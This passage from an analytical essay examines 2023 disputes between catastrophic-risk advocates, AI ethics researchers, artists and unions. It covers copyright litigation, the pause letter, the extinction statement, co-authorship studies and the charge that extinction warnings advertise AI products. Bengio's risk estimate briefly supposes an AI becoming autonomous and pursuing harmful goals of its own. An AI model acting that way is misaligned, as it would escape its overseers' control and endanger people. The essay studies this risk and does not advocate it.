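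That is far more than the cost of training a model. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. But Anthropic could afford the settlement. That same week, it announced that it had raised $13 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so the settlement came to less than four months' revenue.

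Growth in training costs gives a rough estimate of how long a financial loss delays a developer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the leading models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, losing a fifth of its budget sets a developer back about three months, and losing half sets it back nine or ten months. The settlement was about 12% of the $13 billion. If the whole settlement would otherwise have gone into training, it set Anthropic back about seven weeks and did not delay its rivals.

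Those rivals could also avoid a similar payment. Alsup accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, and buying 480,000 books at $20 each would cost less than $10 million.

Anthropic risked having to pay far more at trial than it paid to settle. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, depending on how deliberate the infringement was, so a jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion. An award near the top of that range would probably have ruined Anthropic, which is the best reason to think that a copyright suit could stop a leading developer. But the threat depended on piracy and on the works being registered, and Ortiz and McKernan, like many illustrators, had neglected to register theirs.

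Judges can order remedies other than payment. The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies destroy models, as Ortiz told the Senate, and a court might do the same. But litigation is so slow that the model would usually be obsolete by then. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway allegedly helped to train, will be almost five years old when Orrick holds his hearing.

An injunction against training on any unlicensed work would matter much more, because it would also cover the next model. Millions of people own the text on the web, and no company could get permission from them all. Rebuilding on bought, licensed and machine-generated text might take a developer a few months or several years, and nobody has a good estimate. But US judges do not grant injunctions automatically, and the class the artists want to represent includes only owners of work used in AI image products. None of the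 four defendants was among the developers that catastrophic-risk advocates feared most, and an artists' victory would affect those developers only as a precedent.

It might also come too late for the people covered by Barnett's exception, who expected very powerful AI before December 2027. Orrick's hearing is in September 2027.

### Objections to using copyright

Copyright law applies to models of every size, however harmless or dangerous, and it could deprive safety researchers of data, as Barnett feared.

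Requiring permission to train on copyrighted works may also favor rich companies. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* argues that finding the owners of millions of works and getting their permission is daunting for the wealthiest companies and impossible for smaller ones. Catastrophic-risk advocates might not mind, since a regulator can watch five developers more easily than fifty. But those five would be building the most powerful models, with fewer competitors and more money for lobbying.

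The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, suspects that much of the litigation is a "scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". If so, the copyright owners' interests diverge from the risk advocates' once the owners win, because a developer that has paid for its data can go on training. Artists like Ortiz, who want the right to refuse the use of their work, are closer to the advocates on this point than Getty or Disney are.

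The developers may win. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* reports that two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use as well. Both judges said different economic evidence could have mattered. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against a startup that had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' material to build a legal research tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that a judge in a suit brought by music publishers called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery".

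A final ruling for the developers would leave them safer than they were in 2023, when nobody knew whether training was lawful. Ellen had warned that a badly prepared case could set a precedent against later plaintiffs, and had asked for money partly to pay for better preparation. Orrick let Andersen and the others try again after their first complaint failed, but another judge might not have.

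## AI ethics researchers reject the pause letter and the extinction statement, March to June 2023

The chief executives of Getty Images and Stability AI both signed the pause letter in March 2023, while Getty was suing Stability for copyright infringement. Andersen and the other artists in her lawsuit were also suing Stability, whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, was listed three names below Elon Musk among the signatories.

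Several of the best-known AI ethics researchers rejected the pause letter within days, and in May they rejected the extinction statement as well. AI ethics researchers had looked like more natural allies for catastrophic-risk advocates because they had criticised the same companies for years. Their replies are some of the best evidence on whether the groups concerned with present harms would have refused an alliance.

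### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for every major developer to join a public and verifiable six-month halt, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

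In the pause letter's best-known passage, the signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. Against propaganda they wanted watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media, but on work they asked only for "well-resourced institutions" to help society cope with economic and political disruption.

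The letter is dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no union officer. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), institute staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign. There is no sign that the institute consulted a union, an artists' group or the AI ethics researchers whose work it cited.

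### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reply

The pause letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote lists twelve works in support. One is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had argued that language models do harm without being intelligent in this sense, because the models reproduce prejudices in their training text, consume a lot of energy and fool readers into seeing a mind behind the words. Gebru wrote on Twitter, according to the Mail & Guardian, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper."

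Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, arguing that citing people implies only that they endorse the sentence citing them. This is a weak defence, since the four authors rejected that sentence's description of AI.

On 31 March the four published a joint reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported, and said they had proposed watermarks and similar measures in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations.

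They also objected to the letter's source, the Future of Life Institute. In a passage reproduced by Axbom, who writes about digital ethics, they called it a longtermist organisation with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were not surprised that such an organisation would write the letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

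Their objection to the letter's picture of AI was more practical. People who believe ChatGPT has a mind will trust its answers too readily and may blame the software for harm its makers caused. The four wanted regulators to focus on the companies, which they accused of exploiting people, centralizing power and increasing inequality. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* sums up their priorities as transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices.

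A union could have supported most of this more easily than a pause. Labels for synthetic media had even wider appeal. Sevilla had noted in December that both artists and catastrophic-risk advocates were likely to want them, and now four of the advocates' strongest critics wanted them too. There is no known joint campaign for labels from that spring.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen's reaction was more discouraging for anyone hoping to connect the groups. In the same footnote, the institute cited the 2022 paper she co-wrote, which treated AI already in use as an existential risk factor. She told Reuters that she agreed with some of the letter but not with how it used her work, because AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make war or climate change worse.

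### The extinction statement

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, preferred a shorter text. In the 22-word statement released on 30 May, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi 2023), including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three companies that catastrophic-risk advocates worried about most. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointedly mentions that no leaders from Meta had signed.

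Hendrycks kept the extinction statement short because a longer one can bury its message and people may object to small details (Meyer 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Meyer suspected that company heads liked the lack of detail because it made their technology seem powerful without restricting what they could do. Altman had not signed the pause letter, which would have required OpenAI to stop training.

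The extinction statement's brevity helped to attract executives, but it left out the pause letter's mentions of jobs and propaganda, which were the little that letter had offered other groups. The center called its signatories a "historic coalition" of AI experts, philosophers, lawyers, economists and scientists in several fields, but they included no organised workers.

### Which harms should come first

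After the pause letter, Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, made a similar complaint about the extinction statement in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, asking why anything needs to be an "existential risk" to matter. She preferred a worldview of "let's just help the next person."

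Some critics made this objection in defense of workers and artists. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, complained that the pause letter left out the threat to large numbers of creative workers and the dominance of Google and Microsoft. Bender's list of harms in Vice includes exploitative labor practices, surveillance at borders and the "theft of data and creative work". Both also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms, a claim that other researchers later tested.

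The Future of Life Institute answered that the two sets of problems "are not mutually exclusive". It named discrimination, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among AI's present harms, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. In the version of this answer that Fox Business quoted in early April, the institute only acknowledged the harms and thanked those who worked on them. The current version adds that the harms are "deeply concerning and merit work to solve". The Center for AI Safety did better by making the point the day it published the extinction statement, in a press release that called action on harms "already being felt across the world" crucial.

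These answers rebut the accusation that advocates did not care about present harms. They don't settle whether advocates gave those harms enough attention, since officials have limited time and an organisation can regard two problems as serious while campaigning almost entirely on one. The pause letter also never mentioned discrimination, the main subject of Raji's and Gebru's work.

In June 2023, Bengio rejected the choice between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* proposed a single regulatory framework for all AI harms, centered on human rights. He counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe, even if few people died.

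### Whether such AI was coming

The critics also doubted that anyone was close to building dangerous AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, thought GPT-4 was only an incremental improvement on earlier models. "It's just more data and parameters," she told *The Atlantic* for *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023). She called the extinction warnings a "ghost story", though she later signed one of the joint declarations of 2026. Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in *Vice* to ranking a "very hypothetical" risk with pandemics, which were already harming millions.

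Luccioni's comparison is fair for pandemics, but the statement also mentions nuclear war, and a nuclear war that could destroy civilisation has never happened. A hypothetical risk can still deserve expensive precautions if it is likely enough and bad enough.

Bengio gave a way to estimate how likely. He asked experts for four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build an AI that outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company can afford.
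- B: if so, somebody will deliberately order one to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, somebody will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful goals of its own.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

The chance of catastrophe without new regulation is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

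The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. If someone puts A at 20%, B and C at 50% each and D at 80%, the risk is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 3%. Someone who puts A at 1% and keeps the other estimates gets 0.15%. A large part of the dispute between Bengio and Whittaker was therefore about A.

Bengio admitted that researchers might meet an unforeseen obstacle, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. The Future of Life Institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences if it was right justified acting anyway.

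Whittaker's view of the pace of progress has not held up. Language models have improved so much that researchers now use them to read and classify academic literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used them this way on more than 3,500 papers. The critics had relied heavily on the claim that AI was not becoming much more capable, although more capable AI is not necessarily uncontrollable.

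### Musk, the chief executives and TESCREAL

Distrust of the letter's backers was a separate problem. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and advised it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the Musk Foundation's 2021 contribution at about $4.2 million, which made the foundation the largest listed donor. Reuters first called the foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "major". Musk had also co-founded OpenAI, left on bad terms and incorporated a rival company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

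Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and called the idea that it was meant to slow a competitor "quite hilarious". No evidence contradicts him about the drafting. But Musk's connection to the letter was a liability with other groups, whatever his motives. Dori-Hacohen thought it "pretty rich" for him to warn about propaganda after misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter under his ownership. Unions also had reason to be suspicious, since his car company, Tesla, had long resisted their attempts to organise its workers.

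Critics also questioned the motives of the company heads who signed the extinction statement. "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" Bender asked in Wong's article. Whittaker expected companies to shape and weaken any new agency they asked for, and called such requests "an attempt at regulatory sabotage". Altman asked senators for regulation in May, but within days he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the AI Act proved too strict, a threat he soon withdrew. Vice noted that the act would have required companies to publish summaries of their copyrighted training data, much like the disclosure Ortiz wanted Congress to require.

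Such behaviour is a good reason to distrust Altman's policy proposals, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. It also has little bearing on signatories such as Bengio, who ran no AI company, or Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month and could criticise the industry freely. Wong accepted that some signatories seemed sincere. Some critics would have distrusted the companies even if their leaders were sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

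Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took this distrust furthest. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that hope technology will transform humanity: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend partly from eugenics and supply the motive for building human-level AI. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres accuses longtermists of promoting such AI as humanity's saviour, persuading billionaires to fund it and then panicking at the speed of progress.

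Some signatories' careers support part of this account. Musk helped start OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. But the label covers both people racing to build human-level AI and people who want to stop them, so it is a poor guide to anyone's policy views. Someone can also fear AI without holding any of the seven beliefs. Bengio, for example, came to fear AI because of what language models could do.

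This criticism probably hurt the chances of an alliance more than the dispute over priorities did. A civil-rights organisation can lobby alongside people who rank problems differently, but it would find it much harder to explain to its members why it had joined people whose ideas it associated with eugenics.

### People and proposals on both sides

Some people supported both causes. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has written about how automation can enrich owners at workers' expense, signed the pause letter. So did Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new releases of GPT models. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement and told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

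Bengio had been involved with the *Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI*, which covers discrimination and privacy. Bengio (2023) testified to the Senate in late July, about two weeks after Ortiz, and asked for laws to protect the public from "all current and anticipated risks and harms".

In mid-2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-page paper, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which was the closest a catastrophic-risk organisation came to offering to cooperate. It endorsed three measures that others had already proposed and gave each side a reason to support them.

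Two of the three measures came from AI Now. The first was to stop developers of general-purpose models from using legal disclaimers to escape liability, which would help victims of biased systems and give companies a financial reason to take safety seriously from the start. The second was to regulate models during development, including the choice of training data. The third was the AI Act's requirement that humans be able to override high-risk systems.

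The center contradicted Barnett's advice on training data. It wanted rules to stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying its creators, partly because stricter oversight of data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". Barnett had warned that such a slowdown might make AI less safe. An artist could have shown a legislator the paper as evidence that AI safety experts backed payment for creators.

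There is no sign that anyone did so, or that AI Now and the center ever lobbied together for the measures. A web page is much weaker than a joint letter, but it is evidence against the idea that catastrophic-risk organisations all avoided other groups' demands for fear of diluting their own. It also suggests that a shared programme was available within months of the pause letter and that mostly other obstacles kept the groups apart.

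### How far apart the researchers were

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified authors by the terms in their papers, dropped anyone with only one paper and linked people who had written together.

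Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same camp. The share was lower for each camp separately, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a link between the camps is counted in both camps' figures but only once in the total. If people had chosen co-authors at random, about half of all links would have been within a camp.

However, these calculations require every author to belong to one camp or the other, and 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used both sets of terms. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each to a camp. The 83.1% therefore doesn't show how many researchers worked on both subjects.

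Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same share of authors still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Most of this concentration reflects a few people writing many papers.

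Co-authorship distances between researchers are a better sign of a real but modest divide. Chains of up to five co-authors connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But ethics researchers were even less connected to one another than to safety researchers, with such chains connecting only 15.0% of pairs within ethics.

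Co-authorship is also weak evidence of people's politics. People usually write papers with colleagues who share their methods, and they can sign a letter or testify together without having done research together. The data exclude unions, illustrators and civil-rights campaigners. They also combine six years, so they cannot show whether the 2023 quarrels widened the divide.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's fields. Their study, first published in March 2026, covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, but changed some of their scores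 after reading the model's explanations.

One study classed 95.4% of AI ethics and AI safety papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the rest, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's way of seeing the problem. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores do not show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about making image recognition robust to noise has little reason to discuss racial bias or longtermism. The study also found many subjects that both groups address, including weak regulation and secrecy about training data. For example, ethics researchers studied the use of other people's intellectual property, while safety researchers studied what models memorise.

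Fewer than 1% of these papers were openly hostile. Bender, Gebru, Raji and Whittaker objected on Twitter and in the press, which neither study covers. A union official or an illustrator was much more likely to read Twitter and the press than these papers.

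## The charge that extinction warnings advertise AI products, summer 2023

Bender asked why company heads were still building something they called dangerous, and several writers answered that the warnings were good for business. If they were right, catastrophic-risk advocates were giving free publicity to the companies they wanted to restrain, and a union or an artists' group would have good reason to avoid the advocates.

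### Vinsel's criti-hype

The term criti-hype comes from *You're Doing It Wrong*, a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. He used it to criticise writers who repeat a company's boasts while condemning the company, not to accuse companies of faking their own fear.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, gives a good example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion recognition software to identify dissidents with great accuracy. The software probably can't do this, because there is good scientific evidence that people do not show emotions uniformly. A law based on Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also support the sellers' claim that the software works. The paper contrasts such "wishful worries"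 with "actual agonies", and credits campaigners in Europe with shifting the AI Act's treatment of emotion recognition toward the actual agonies.

Criticism is criti-hype only if the seller's claims are exaggerated, and Vinsel thought those about generative AI were. In *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he wrote that AI's boosters and the Future of Life Institute, despite their differences, were "united in promoting feverish visions of the future". AI has since become far more capable than most such critics expected in 2023, so "criti-hype" fits the pause letter much less well than it fits Merkley's worry.

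The novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow had applied the term to AI a few weeks before the pause letter, in Pluralistic's *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. He suspected that Altman's fear of his own product might be a pose. He also wrote that people worried about artists were right to be concerned about image and voice generators, but often expressed that concern in ways that helped the companies selling them. He thought creative workers should ask whether their bosses would use the tools to push down wages.

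### The argument as critics made it in 2023

Two days after the pause letter reached the press, the columnist Brian Merchant published the fullest early version of the charge in the Los Angeles Times, *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He argued that OpenAI was selling power, so it did not need to worry about scaring customers. Fear made people curious to try ChatGPT. More important for revenue, it persuaded corporate managers that they would fall behind their rivals unless they bought the software too. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that fear of falling behind had driven much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* later shortened the argument to "The paranoia is the marketing."

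Other critics were more concerned with governments. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

- A warning that AI could end humanity makes the product look extraordinarily powerful.
- This brings the companies investment and customers.
- It also makes their executives the experts whom governments consult.
- The resulting rules suit companies that are already large.
- The harms that AI does now receive less attention, money and law.

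These claims are all about effects, and they could be true even if everyone who signed the extinction statement was sincere. Some critics added a claim about motive, that executives issued the warnings to get these results. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested two such motives in tweets that PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* quoted. One was that dealing with AI's effects on labor or privacy would cost the companies money, while guarding against a machine that wakes up would not. The other was that they wanted people to think they had "split the atom again". Yet Calo accepted that many signatories believed what they had signed.

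In late June, the influential scientific journal *Nature* made the charge in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They also thought that such talk fuelled a race between nations and let a few executives dominate the debate.

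PC Gamer suspected that the warnings would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, in this case by keeping out new competitors. The editors expected the warnings to lead to less regulation. Both could be right only if governments wrote rules for future systems and put off rules for present ones.

### Investment and customers

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested several of these claims in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral. They accepted that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and frightened people.

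The timing supports them. Microsoft agreed to its $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023, before either the pause letter or the extinction statement. Merchant's best evidence was about jobs. OpenAI had just co-written a study which estimated that about 19% of jobs could have at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. A manager who wants to save on wages may well buy software because of that estimate, but has no obvious reason to buy it because of a warning about extinction.

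Critics can reply that the warnings helped OpenAI indirectly. Merchant argued that the company had spent years building a reputation as a careful research institute, so people believed its claims about its technology when it began selling products. An investor who thinks a system could become powerful enough to be dangerous probably also thinks it could become valuable. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much money the warnings brought in.

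### Licenses in 2023 and lobbying afterwards

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the US might require licenses and tests for AI models above a certain level of ability. Nine days later, Microsoft called for licensing the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing requirement in the framework they published that September, but Congress did not pass it.

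The critics had reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI could have obtained a license more easily than a new company trying to catch up. But the licensing requirement would have applied to OpenAI first, and smaller companies below the threshold would not have needed a license.

OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit a plan to shut out small rivals by law. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train, which few small rivals were building. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". This supports the simpler suspicion that the company welcomed regulation in general but fought it when binding rules came near. Whittaker had expected something similar. Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed the extinction statement, behaved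 differently, endorsing a California law on safety disclosure in 2025.

The claim that warnings gave AI companies access to governments is harder to judge. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives had plenty of access while playing down the dangers of their products. AI executives probably owed their access mostly to their companies' size too. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give the critics' best counterexample in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. In the summer of 2023, the heads of AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Bender and Hanna call "toothless" and aimed at imagined apocalypses. The commitments did rely on the companies' good faith, but they also included watermarks for AI-generated content and research on bias and privacy.

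### Whether the executives meant it

Lazar and colleagues proposed a test of company heads' sincerity the day after the extinction statement. They said that any who believed existing AI or its immediate successors might wipe out humanity should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, which none of them did.

But a sincere person can fail this test. In Grace's game, a player who expects the other to build loses less by building too. Altman could have reasoned that way. He wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A critic could answer that the belief became useful to him once he had a product to sell.

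Merchant was less certain about motive than his column suggests. In *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), he told the interviewer, Justin Hendrix, that he did not know whether the strategy was fully conscious, though he thought executives must by then have noticed how much news coverage each apocalyptic remark brought them. Hendrix raised the best argument for OpenAI, which was that it was volunteering to discuss the harms of its products, while social media executives had taken about two decades and many subpoenas to do so. Merchant gave the company some credit for this, but asked why its claims had become most alarming, and its technology most secret, just as it stood to make the most money.

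Resignations are better evidence of sincerity than anything a chief executive says. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #81*) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Such an accusation from a departing employee is bad publicity for the company. Critics can fairly reply that sincere people may be wrong, and that such a warning makes the technology sound powerful whoever gives it, but neither point supports the charge that the warnings are a sales technique.

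Price, a philosopher, objected to arguments about motive altogether. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied booster parts for the space shuttle *Challenger*, warned that cold could make its seals fail. NASA officials treated the engineers with disdain, and the shuttle exploded. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. He suggested a crude threshold for dangers to the whole species: the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. *Nature*'s editors, he argued, could not possibly have known that the risk from AI was so low.

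Price's argument is a strong reply to anyone who wanted to stop discussing extinction. It is a weaker reply to the charge of advertising, because a warning can be worth heeding and still enrich the person who gives it. Price also accepts that motives matter when they affect the credibility of the advice, and the critics said Altman's motives did.

### Whether present harms lost attention

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention or policy away from present harms mattered most to labor, artists and civil-rights groups, because it meant that catastrophic-risk advocates were hurting them. It is also the part of the charge with the most evidence.

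Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across subjects. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

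The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February, 3,000 people in the US | May, 3,000 in the US and UK | June, 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
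| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. If anything, the extinction headlines made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could do immediate harm. Across all the groups in June, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

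So reading a few headlines about extinction probably does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. The critics' best reply is that the experiment didn't force anyone to choose. Participants could rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but a committee that spends a hearing on extinction cannot spend the same hearing on facial recognition, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two grants. Participants also answered immediately after reading, and by 2024 even those who read no headlines in the experiment had lived through a year of extinction news.

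Evidence about institutions is less rigorous. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, pointed out that limited attention does not by itself prove the distraction claim. Concern about extinction could take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Grunewald found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. But ChatGPT had made all AI topics more prominent that year, so interest in present harms might have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

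Policymakers' decisions are better evidence against the claim. Swoboda and colleagues note that Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. The critics can point to the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this emphasis was natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming before habitat loss. They also concede that some distraction may occur, because removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction.

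### Effects on alliances

The charge made cooperation harder even where the two sides wanted the same measures. In August 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan 2023) proposed audits and human oversight as remedies for both present and catastrophic harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also argued that work on present harms would reduce the risk of extinction, but concluded that preventing extinction did not need to be a global priority. A union could have supported audits on either argument, but if it had repeated the extinction warning, critics it might respect would have said it was promoting the software of its members' employers.

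It is not known how often this charge discouraged anyone from cooperating. Roytburg and Miller name the distraction claim as one of two tensions that limit cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, but they assume this without testing it. Those who made the charge in 2023 were mostly columnists, scholars and editors. No statement has turned up in which a union or an artists' group gave it as a reason to refuse an alliance.

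Catastrophic-risk advocates had made the charge easier to believe. The Center for AI Safety publicised the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei because they showed that even the industry was worried. Those signatures did the most damage to the statement's credibility among people who already distrusted the industry.

Some critics later softened their position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said they also took long-term risks seriously but still wanted accountability to come first. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of the industry, called it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss warnings as advertising while AI was causing a jobs crisis. Telling workers that AI is overrated does little to help those who are losing work to it. But the charge has lasted,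 and in April 2026 BBC Future published *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*.

In 2023 the critics also supported workers in their disputes over AI, which the extinction statement did not do. Bender and Hanna's article, which calls extinction warnings hype, defends the Hollywood strikers and accuses studio heads of scheming to buy permanent rights to AI copies of actors for a day's pay.

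## The Hollywood strikes and their AI terms, May to December 2023

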